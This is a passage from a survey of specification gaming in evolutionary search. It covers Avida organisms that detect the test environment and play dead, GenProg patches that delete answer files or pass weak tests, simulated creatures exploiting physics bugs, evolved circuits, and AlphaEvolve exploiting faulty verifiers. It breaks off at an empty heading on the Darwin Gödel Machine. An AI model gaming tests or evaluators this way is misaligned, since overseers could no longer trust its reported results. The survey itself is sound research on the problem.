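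Comparing organisms with their ancestors also kept replication rates from rising step by step over generations. Suppose an ancestor replicates at a rate of 100 and a mutant with a rate of 110 passes the test by chance. If the system compares each organism only with its parent, the mutant's offspring can also replicate at 110, and a later mutant that passes by chance can be even faster. If the system compares the offspring with the earlier ancestor, they are still too fast. The published description doesn't specify how far back Ofria's comparison went.

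An organism could now avoid deletion only by replicating no faster than its ancestors, which was what Ofria had wanted from the beginning.

### Two accounts by the same experimenter

The science writer Carl Zimmer reported the episode in a 2005 Discover article based on interviews with the Avida team, thirteen years before Lehman and colleagues did. In both versions, Ofria tested mutants and killed the ones that had improved, but the population kept improving, and the organisms turned out to be responding to the numbers he fed them in the test. The two accounts differ in three respects.

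The first is Ofria's purpose. According to the magazine, he wanted to see what would happen if he stopped organisms from adapting. According to the 2018 paper, he wanted to separate the effects of rewarded functions from robustness to mutation. The two purposes are compatible, since studying robustness required him to stop adaptation through rewarded functions.

Discover reports that the organisms stopped processing numbers in the test, while the 2018 paper reports that they stopped replicating. An organism that only stopped processing numbers would lose its rewards and appear to replicate at an ordinary speed, and one that stopped replicating would appear dead. Either would pass the test, but the two behaviours would need different mutations. Ofria's phrase in the magazine, "Let's play dead", fits the paper's account better.

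The accounts differ most on how the episode ended. The magazine mentions no repairs and quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting", but the 2018 paper describes a successful repair. He may have found it after the interview. But if the episode belongs to research published in 2001, he had probably finished with the problem by 2005, and the remark was an exaggeration for a journalist. Zimmer dates the experiment only as "not long ago", which is too vague to decide between these explanations.

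Both accounts come from Ofria, a co-author of the 2018 paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Muehlhauser's post quotes the 2018 passage in full and adds no evidence about the runs. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as first-hand and fact-checked, but they don't explain what they checked in this case.

Nobody appears to have published a methods paper or data for the episode, so there are no published figures for how many populations Ofria ran, how often the halting response evolved or how long the final repair held. Ofria and Wilke's summary of the 2001 research describes the evolution of the paired strains and the competitions between them, and includes no rule that deletes improved mutants. The finding about robustness therefore doesn't seem to depend on the test that failed.

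Ray printed part of the code of the Tierra program with the doubled block, but for Avida, readers have to rely on the recollection of the person who ran the experiment. There is good reason to believe the episode happened broadly as he describes it, because he knew the software as well as anyone and Avida's organisms could do each step. His account doesn't show whether such responses are common.

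Like Tierra's programs, the organisms could run only on their virtual machine, but Ofria told Discover he expected that harmful computer viruses would one day evolve the way his organisms did.

### Correct answers without the intended work

Organisms had already exploited the rewards in an earlier version of Avida. Inputs were originally 16 bits long, and Ofria and Wilke recall that organisms quickly evolved to guess at random, because guessing often took less time than computing the answer. Avida checked only the output, so it rewarded guesses that happened to be right.

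The team lengthened the inputs from 16 bits to 32, which raised the number of possible values from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion. A blind guess at any particular answer became 65,536 times less likely to succeed. The scoring rule stayed the same, but guessing was now too unreliable to be worth the time.

Ofria and Wilke call this error easy to find and fix, and warn that other errors won't be. They advise experimenters to step through some of the evolved programs and work out how they function. In the test-environment episode, Ofria could see from the replication rates that something was wrong, but he still had to find out what the organisms were responding to.

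Lehman and colleagues describe, alongside Ofria's case, an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune on catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it has learned when it learns something new. They evolved networks to control simple agents, with connections that could change during an agent's life. Each agent encountered a series of objects several times and received a reward or a punishment for eating them. The researchers randomized which objects were edible in every generation so that agents would have to learn which ones to eat instead of inheriting that knowledge.

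Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could not have been learning which objects were poisonous. The researchers found that they had always alternated food and poison. A network could get every answer right by reversing its most recent reward, eating one item and refusing the next, whatever the items were.

The researchers solved the problem by putting the items in random order. Random inputs had not been enough in Avida, where candidates were judged differently. In this experiment, an agent had to deal correctly with a long series of items. An agent that merely alternated would be right only about half the time on a random series, so a network that learned could outscore it. Ofria's test in Avida required a mutant to pass only once, so a mutant that computed the function half the time had an even chance of passing.

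## Program repair: evolved patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug

Software engineers have used evolution to repair ordinary programs, such as web servers and image tools. The best-known system is GenProg, which researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico first published in 2009. It makes random changes to a faulty program and uses the program's tests to choose which versions to breed from. Unlike the programs in Tierra and Avida, these versions don't copy themselves, and they run as ordinary software rather than inside a special virtual machine.

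Some candidates passed the tests by producing nothing, and one deleted the files that held the correct answers. Researchers at MIT examined 414 patches that GenProg's developers had reported and judged only five correct.

### How GenProg searches for a patch

The user gives GenProg the program's source code, a test that the program fails because of the bug, and several tests that it passes. The passing tests represent behaviour that a patch must preserve. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *GenProg*, describe the search:

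1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes. It changes only statements that the failing test executes, and rarely changes those that a passing test also executes.
2. It creates 40 variants of the program by deleting statements, inserting copies of statements from elsewhere in the program, or swapping statements.
3. It compiles each variant, runs the tests and calculates a score.
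4. It discards variants that don't compile or that pass no tests, and chooses parents from the rest, favouring high scores.
5. It recombines the parents' changes and adds new mutations to produce the next generation.
6. It stops when a variant passes every test, or after ten generations. It then strips out any change that the successful variant doesn't need to pass the tests, which leaves a short patch.

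GenProg can't write new statements, so it reuses ones already in the program. The researchers reasoned that a program with a mistake in one place often handles a similar situation correctly in another. For example, the web server nullhttpd didn't check the length a sender claimed for submitted data, so an attacker could overflow its memory. Another part of the server did check the length, and GenProg's published patch sent submissions to that part instead.

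Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, recalls that GenProg's first attempt to repair this server removed the server's ability to accept submitted data. The team had written five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching the home page. After they added a sixth, GenProg produced a good repair.

The scoring explains the difference. In the published experiments, each test that the original program passed was worth 1 point and the test that it failed was worth 10. Weimer doesn't describe the sixth test, but suppose it submitted some harmless data and checked the response:

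| Version of the server | Score with five normal tests | Score with six normal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the fault | 5 | 6 |
| Submissions removed | 15 | 15 |
| Fault repaired | 15 | 16 |

With five tests, removing the feature scored as well as repairing it. Random changes are probably also more likely to remove a feature than to repair it, because deleting one statement can disable a feature, while a repair requires the right statement in the right place.

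### An empty list, deleted answers and sleeping programs

Weimer's talk is also a source for three cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers out of order.

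The constraint was a scoring rule, which failed because the tests checked only whether the program's output was in order. A sorting program must also keep all the numbers it received. Weimer reports that adding tests again led to a better repair.

In another experiment, candidates scored higher the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the stored files. The scoring software gave full marks when the files were missing, so that candidate and all its peers got perfect scores. According to Weimer, this happened in a version of GenProg that altered low-level machine instructions instead of source code.

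This scoring rule also had a loophole, but the candidate could exploit it only because the files were not protected from changes. Read-only access would have prevented this exploit, though the fault in the scoring software would have remained.

Selection played a smaller role in this case than the story suggests. After one program deleted the files, the other candidates also got perfect scores, so the deletion gave that program no advantage over them. A single deletion was enough to stop the scores from distinguishing good candidates from bad ones.

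Mutations can create loops that never end, so researchers on one project wrote a limit on each candidate's processor time into the fitness function to get rid of programs that would never finish. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. They stayed within the limit because a sleeping program waits without computing anything. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

Neither account explains how the sleeping programs scored on the rest of their tests. A program that only sleeps prints nothing, so it could pass only a test that doesn't require output, such as Weimer's example of a test that passes unless particular text appears in the output. Weimer advises engineers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test.

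### Candidates with access to the whole machine

Other candidates caused damage outside the tests. Weimer lists some that shut down the command shell that had launched them, and some that sent developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. Others kept allocating memory until Linux began killing processes to free some, sometimes including GenProg itself.

Selection probably didn't favour all of these behaviours, because a candidate that brings down GenProg ends the search and leaves no descendants. When a real program can send email and allocate unlimited memory, a random change to its code can make it do so.

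Le Goues and colleagues recommend running the tests in a virtual machine or other sandbox (a restricted environment) "for full safety". This would protect the rest of the computer, but not the answer files if they were in the sandbox with the candidates. To prevent the deleted-file case, the experimenter has to keep whatever is used to judge the candidates where they cannot access it.

### Re-examining the reported patches

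The anecdotes don't show how often GenProg's patches were wrong. The project's largest study, *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012), appeared to show that GenProg worked well, reporting fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. The bugs came from eight open-source programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The 105 runs cost a total of $403 in rented computing, according to SIGEVO's record of a prize the work won, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

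Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT checked these results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They downloaded the reported patches, applied them, recompiled the programs and checked the output for every test input. They called a patch *plausible* if all the output was correct, then studied each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the bug.

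They did the same for two related systems that don't use evolution. RSRepair tries changes at random, and AE is designed to avoid testing changes that are equivalent to one another.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
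| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs correctly fixed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

GenProg had therefore fixed 2 of the 105 bugs, not 55. About 95 per cent of its plausible patches only deleted a single piece of functionality, either by removing a statement or block of code or by adding a command that made the program skip it. Qi and colleagues also note that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes by the programs' developers, although the paper keeps these in the count.

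Most of the 414 patches were not even plausible. They passed because many of the tests didn't check the output. For libtiff, a set of tools for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program reported finishing without an error, and 137 patches that produced wrong output passed these scripts.

The patches for the programming language PHP exposed a different fault. PHP's test script is written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the version of PHP that it was testing. A broken candidate could therefore crash its own test script. GenProg then discarded the part of the status code that records a crash and read only the other part, where zero meant success. Weimer recalls that GenProg's "fix" in such cases was a version of PHP that always crashed. Of the 196 patches reported for PHP, 29 were plausible.

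Qi and colleagues' judgements of which patches are correct are unusually easy to check, although correctness can be a matter of opinion. They wrote a test that exposes the error in every plausible patch they called incorrect, and the patches they called correct behave the same way as the developers' own fixes. The group was building repair systems that competed with GenProg, which gave it a reason to look for faults, but it published its tests and analyses.

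### Why deleting code passed the tests

Often the only test that used the buggy feature was the one the program failed, so a patch could pass the tests by disabling the feature.

One of the libtiff bugs was in a check for numbers too large for the program to handle. In one test, the check rejected something it should have accepted, but no test required it to reject anything dangerous. The generated patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code on someone else's computer. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files.

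Deleting code is sometimes the right repair. Le Goues and colleagues had already reported that 7 of the 16 patches in their earlier experiments only deleted code, and argued that this need not cause harm. For example, one patch limited a directory server to 127 types of message tag, but the server's requests used only about 30. For two of the bugs that Qi and colleagues studied, the developers' own fix only deleted a conditional statement.

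To find out how much deletion alone could achieve, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali tries possible deletions in a fixed order, without random mutation or breeding. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for two.

Evolution therefore seems to have contributed little to these results. For most of the bugs, the original program failed only one test. A variant either passed that test or failed it, so selection had no partial improvements to build on. Qi and colleagues argue that an evolutionary search then easily turns into a random one. Random changes were enough to produce patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug.

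This differs from Tierra, where hyper-parasites and cheaters evolved through a long series of changes. It also means that the 104 deletions are better evidence of how easy weak tests are to satisfy than of what selection can achieve.

### What happened when the tests improved

Lehman and colleagues report that in the three anecdotes, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to working repairs. Qi and colleagues tried something similar on a larger scale. They corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds wherever it had produced an incorrect patch.

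GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When the researchers added two more tests to expose these and ran GenProg again, it found no patches.

One likely reason is that GenProg could not have produced most of the correct patches. Another system from the MIT group considered a wider range of changes, which included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could make only three of those patches. Better tests can keep selection from favouring bad patches, but they don't expand the range of patches that mutation can produce.

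Better tests did help in another study, co-written by Claire Le Goues, the lead author of both 2012 GenProg papers. It tried GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs in small programs written by novices. According to the summary in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches* (2019), patches that fitted the available tests too closely often broke features that those tests barely covered, and test suites with higher coverage led to better patches. The results may differ from those at MIT because the programs were small, and GenProg is more likely to be able to generate a correct patch for a small program.

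The GenProg researchers defined a repair as a set of changes that makes a program pass all its tests. By that definition, a patch that removes an untested feature is a repair, and their 2012 paper on the algorithm calls all such patches "acceptable". By 2013, two years before the MIT re-analysis, Weimer had partly moved away from this position. He told an audience that a repair could be no better than the tests used to check it, and that researchers were simply trusting whoever supplied those tests.

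He also commented on a draft of the re-analysis, and Qi and colleagues understood that GenProg's developers were correcting the testing software. On the project website it hosts, the research group squaresLab now asks researchers to use a newer set of bugs, ManyBugs, for all future experiments. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) looked back on the project in an award lecture titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

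The problem also appeared outside GenProg's original set of bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes a trial of three repair methods, including GenProg and Kali, on 224 bugs in Java programs. According to Qi and colleagues, only 8 of the 42 plausible patches that the researchers examined by hand were undoubtedly correct. The researchers had to rewrite GenProg for Java, so their version may not have behaved exactly like the original, and only one person judged each patch.

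## Simulated bodies, robots and circuits that used faults or regained disabled parts

Researchers usually responded to a bad GenProg patch by adding another test. Those who evolve simulated animals and robots have also had to fix their scoring one loophole at a time. Some of them found mistakes in the simulated physics too, when creatures evolved to move by exploiting them. In other experiments, evolved designs regained abilities that a disabled part normally provides, or depended on components that seemed disconnected.

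### Creatures that fell over and creatures that somersaulted

In 1994 Karl Sims, of the computer company Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each genome described a body and the network that drove its joints. A population typically had 300 creatures, and the best-scoring fifth survived to produce the next generation.

To evolve walking, Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some turned a somersault as they landed, which carried them further.

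A rough calculation shows why this worked. When a uniform tower topples, its centre of gravity moves sideways by about half the tower's height. A 2-metre tower therefore moves 1 metre, an average of 0.1 metres per second over ten seconds, and a 4-metre tower averages 0.2. The genome stored each block's size as a number, which mutation usually changed by a small amount, so selection could build a tower gradually. Walking is harder to evolve because several joints have to push at the right times.

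Sims solved this by letting every creature collapse before the test began. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of gravity stopped sinking, then measured its speed. For swimmers, he measured distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles scored poorly, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that a single push at the start was not enough.

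Krčah proposed a faster way to evolve robots' bodies and controllers together in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (2008). Lehman and colleagues describe his attempts to breed creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced towers tall enough to score well while standing still.

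Krčah then changed the score to how far the block that started closest to the ground got from it during the test. A tower that stood still would now score nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up.

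The table compares the two scores with one that Sims used for his own jumping creatures. His score was based on the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment, and it was the greatest value that height reached. The first creature's size and jump come from Krčah's experiment, and the other dimensions are invented.

| Creature | Height of centre of gravity | Height of the block that started lowest | Height of whichever part is lowest |
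|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm tall, jumps 7 cm | about 15 cm | 7 cm | 7 cm |
| 70 cm tower, stands still | 35 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole with a heavy head, somersaults | about 60 cm | up to 70 cm | close to 0 |

Krčah's second score followed one particular block, which ruled out the tower but rewarded the somersault. The somersault would have scored almost nothing under Sims's version, because the head is near the ground while the foot is in the air.

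Even that score depended on the simulator working correctly. Some of Sims's jumpers knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a way that triggered a bug in the collision code, which threw them into the air. Because they had actually left the simulated ground, no change to how he measured height would have excluded them.

### Free energy and a force recorded as zero

Sims's swimmers got energy from nowhere by twitching small body parts very quickly. The physics simulator was supposed to prevent this, whatever a creature's genome.

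The cause was the Euler method, a simple way of calculating motion in short steps. It treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but can add energy to fast ones.

The effect is easiest to see in a part that swings back and forth on a spring, a much simpler system than Sims's creatures. Let *x* be its position, *v* its velocity, *ω* its rate of swing in radians per second, and Δ*t* the length of a step. The Euler method calculates:

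- new position = *x* + *v*Δ*t*
- new velocity = *v* − *ω*²*x*Δ*t*

The energy of the part is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*², and in reality it stays constant. If the new position and velocity go into that expression, two terms cancel and the result is:

**energy after one step = energy before × (1 + *ω*²Δ*t*²)**

Suppose each step lasts a hundredth of a second. A part that takes about six seconds to swing back and forth (*ω* = 1) gains 0.01 per cent in energy per step, or about 1 per cent in a second. A part that swings ten times as fast gains 1 per cent per step, and after a second it has 2.7 times its initial energy. A creature that can push against the water with such a part can get thrust without supplying the energy for it.

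By the time Sims published, he was using a more accurate method that estimated its error and adjusted its step length. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, a web page about the project, Sims mentions a reel of "bloopers" that shows some of the creatures' unexpected methods.

Other researchers had similar problems. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes several projects that recreated Sims's work on ordinary PCs, and points out deficiencies in the ready-made physics software available. Nick Cheney and his colleagues later evolved soft robots made of many cells, in a simulator that saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, and during the long steps their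 lowest cells sank into the ground. The simulator pushed these cells out again, which made the robots vibrate and move across the floor. The team had to raise the minimum robot size, increase the damping at the ground and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

Robert Feldt's 1997 study of aircraft braking involved a different kind of numerical fault. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, it hooks a cable attached to two drums, and pressure on the drums slows it down. Feldt evolved software to control the pressure so that the aircraft would stop quickly without too much force on the airframe, hook, cable or pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

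Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. Lower force meant a higher score, so a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft got a perfect score.

Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but floating-point numbers normally overflow to a special value for infinity. Rolling over is typical of whole-number arithmetic, so the exact fault is unclear from their account.

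Evolution probably found the fault quickly because some of the first random candidates braked violently enough to overflow the number at once. Gradual improvement would have led away from the fault, since braking harder worsens a controller's score until the number overflows. Feldt later proposed using evolution to find bugs in software.

### A disabled gripper and a dead motor

Sims and Feldt could correct their simulators. In the next two cases, nothing suggests that the physics was wrong. Each involved a robot arm that had lost the use of a part and did its task another way.

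The first arm had to move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. Ecarlat and colleagues (cited by Lehman and colleagues) used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which divides the possible outcomes into cells, like squares on a map, and keeps the best controller found for each cell. With a working gripper, the arm could pick up the box and throw it into a basket.

The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could no longer open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. MAP-Elites found controllers that made the arm grip the box anyway:

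1. With its gripper closed, the arm pushed the box towards its own base.
2. It moved the gripper closer to the base.
3. It swept quickly across the table and hit the box, which forced the fingers open and ended up held firmly between them.
4. It carried the box to a new position.

The researchers had removed the controller's ability to open the fingers, but the fingers could still move when something pushed them hard enough. Locking them in place would have stopped the box from forcing them apart.

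The algorithm also favoured any controller that gripped the box, because an arm can move a box to many places by holding it but to only a few by pushing it. Once one controller had forced the gripper open, slightly altered copies of it could fill one empty cell after another.

The second arm was disabled by accident. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm, OSCAR-6, to a target point in the air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. They watched the arm and discovered that a bug had switched off its main motor, which turned the whole robot towards its target.

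The arm still reached distant targets. It turned its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia turned the entire robot a little. It repeated this until it reached the target. The difference in speed must have mattered, because the two swings would cancel out on a base that turned without resistance. Presumably friction held the base still during the slow swing but not during the fast one.

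This arm had no rule to get around, so it is weaker evidence about constraints than the gripper. But it shows how easily a loss of function can go unnoticed, since the scores still reached the required level and the only sign of the dead motor was the delay.

Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a wide range of gaits for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep walking after damage. They used the MAP-Elites search algorithm to look for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

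In all three experiments, the researchers assumed that an ability required the part that normally provides it: the gripper's motor for gripping, the main motor for turning, and the feet for walking. But the algorithms selected controllers by where the box, the arm or the robot ended up, and other parts could produce the same movements.

### A circuit with parts that seemed disconnected

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit in which the connections between parts were a misleading guide to which parts mattered. Engineers rely partly on those connections to decide which parts of a circuit matter.

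In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can reconfigure. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A genome of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set what the cells did and how they connected to their neighbours. Thompson loaded every genome onto the real chip and measured how the circuit behaved, so simulator errors could not affect the results.

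The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson supplied none. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure periods around 100,000 times longer than a cell's delay.

Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At first, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output scored slightly above zero because of small effects in the measuring equipment, and evolution could not progress beyond these useless circuits. Thompson adjusted two constants in the formula until such circuits scored zero.

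He ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. After 220 generations the best circuit still mostly copied its input. By about generation 4,100 the last stray pulses had disappeared, and the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. He first traced every path along which a cell could affect the output and discarded everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. Separately, he fixed cells at constant values and checked for any loss of performance. Only 32 cells affected performance, but they included some he had discarded because no path led from them to the output.

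Holding one of the disconnected cells in the top left corner constant caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but doing the same to one at the bottom right did severe damage. No other cell used that cell's output, although two live signals passed through it on their way to other cells. Thompson suggested that the disconnected cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He later traced their influence to timing, as they lay on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delays mattered. He still could not fully explain how the circuit measured the length of a tone. One guess was that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly gained or lost charge.

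Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it had experienced during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output for one of the tones began to flicker briefly to the wrong value. Lehman and colleagues describe a stronger dependence on temperature, writing that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. They also write that it exploited the peculiarities of one chip.

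He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another in the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. After 100 more generations, performance in the new corner was perfect.

The circuit broke no rule, because Thompson had deliberately left out the usual ones. He explains that human designers cannot calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a chip affects every other, so they divide a circuit into parts, restrict how the parts may interact, and reason only about the permitted interactions. Those restrictions determine which connections a circuit diagram lists as relevant. An evolutionary search doesn't need that list, because it measures the behaviour of the whole chip and keeps whatever improves the score. If a change to an unconnected cell alters a delay in a useful way, selection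 preserves it as it would a useful change to the wiring.

### An oscillator that became a radio

In a later experiment, circuits depended on objects outside the hardware. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe Layzell's attempts to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly alternating signal. He connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and set a target frequency of 25 kHz. He provided no capacitors, which conventional oscillators use for timing.

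Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise. In words, the score was:

**score = output strength + *k* × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (25 kHz − distance from 25 kHz)**

The constant *k* sets the weight given to frequency. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. At 60 Hz or below, only output strength counted, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not score as an oscillation.

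Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, reaching the target frequency to within 1 per cent. In other runs, circuits scored well, but Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope and found that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs. The equipment took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

The metal tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to an open programmable switch, which a circuit diagram would show as a break, but an open switch with a very high resistance is a good input for a faint signal. When someone held a hand near one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

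Layzell had anticipated one outside signal, the mains, and excluded it. Radio signals still earned credit because the score rewarded strong output of any kind and checked only briefly that it was steady. He could not have dropped the reward for strength, because the successful oscillators needed it to get started. Thompson had faced the same difficulty in earlier attempts, which failed when the score registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Giving partial credit helps a search make progress, but it also rewards results that only look like progress.

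Other circuits of Layzell's depended on lab equipment outside the circuit. Some stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because current had been flowing through it to earth. Some oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading these oscillators made them work again, whether or not the iron was on, unless he set the switches in a different order.

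Bird and Layzell argue that evolution in a simulation could never construct a new kind of sensor like this, because the programmer has to specify in advance how the environment can affect the circuit. They are right about radio waves, which a simulated circuit can't receive unless someone has simulated them. But a simulation also contains interactions that its programmer didn't specify, though only ones its code can compute. Sims and Feldt had not specified free energy or a vanishing force, and both came from the arithmetic of their simulators.

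Thompson proposed making evolved circuits less dependent on their surroundings by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it did under all of them. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would then score badly on the others. He thought this could work but did not promise it, since no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions. The experimenter also has to know which conditions to vary. Chips, temperatures and voltages are obvious candidates, but an experimenter would probably not think to vary whether the soldering iron was plugged in.

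## Evolutionary search in which language models write the changes

GenProg could only delete, copy or swap statements that a program already contained, and it picked its changes at random. In newer systems, a language model trained on large amounts of human text and code writes the changes, and it can add statements that appear nowhere in the original program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes an early example, Evolution through Large Models. Joel Lehman, lead author of the 2018 collection of anecdotes, published it with colleagues in 2023.

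These searches have also produced programs that scored well without doing the intended work. The cause is harder to identify than in Tierra or Avida, because the model may have had access to the rule when it wrote the code that got around it.

### Blind and informed variation

These searches keep GenProg's cycle of scoring programs and breeding from the best, but they replace random mutation with edits written by a language model. The model receives the code of a high-scoring parent, usually with a task description and some earlier results, and writes an edited version. An automatic evaluator scores the new program, which may then become a parent.

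Mutation in Tierra and Avida is *blind*, because the chance of a change doesn't depend on whether it would help. A language model's edits are *informed*, because the model's training and prompt affect which changes it proposes, but they can still make a program worse.

Unlike random mutation, a language model can use a hint in its prompt, and an experiment with AlphaEvolve, a system of this kind from Google DeepMind, shows how much that can matter. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small Nikodym sets. These are sets of points chosen so that every point of a finite space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out a number of points that grew like *q* log *q*. When the researchers ran the experiment again and told it that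 leaving out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached it. Ignoring constant factors, *q*<sup>3/2</sup> is about eleven times *q* log *q* when *q* = 10,201.

### AlphaEvolve and weak verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36, leaving eight where it fell short. Google DeepMind (2026) has since credited it with better bounds on Ramsey numbers, a classic problem in combinatorics.

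The researchers usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, instead of programs that write one down directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore start a search that goes through millions of candidates and takes little compute. The same evaluator checks every candidate, so if it has a fault, the search has many chances to find a candidate that triggers it.

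Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One fault was that the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a problem requires a function that is never negative and the evaluator checks it at every hundredth, the function 1 − 3 sin²(100π*x*) would pass the check because it equals 1 at every point checked, even though it falls to −2 halfway between them. Another fault was that the evaluator relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

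In a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*, Tao calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the verification code. He mentions degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones.

Forgiving scores are hard to avoid, for the same reason as in Layzell's oscillator experiments. One of the 67 problems is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The researchers could have counted the touching cylinders, but a score based on the distances between them worked better because it rewarded near misses. An arrangement could then score almost perfectly without any two cylinders touching, so someone has to check the final answer separately.

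Mathematicians can often rule out loopholes by proving the result, since a function that passes only at the sampled points could not be proved correct. Another AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of some of the constructions that AlphaEvolve found, and the researchers compared it with the sizes they had computed. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a formal proof that a computer could check. The study does not report how many of the 67 problems produced loopholes during the search.

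### A perfect score from the Darwin Gödel Machine

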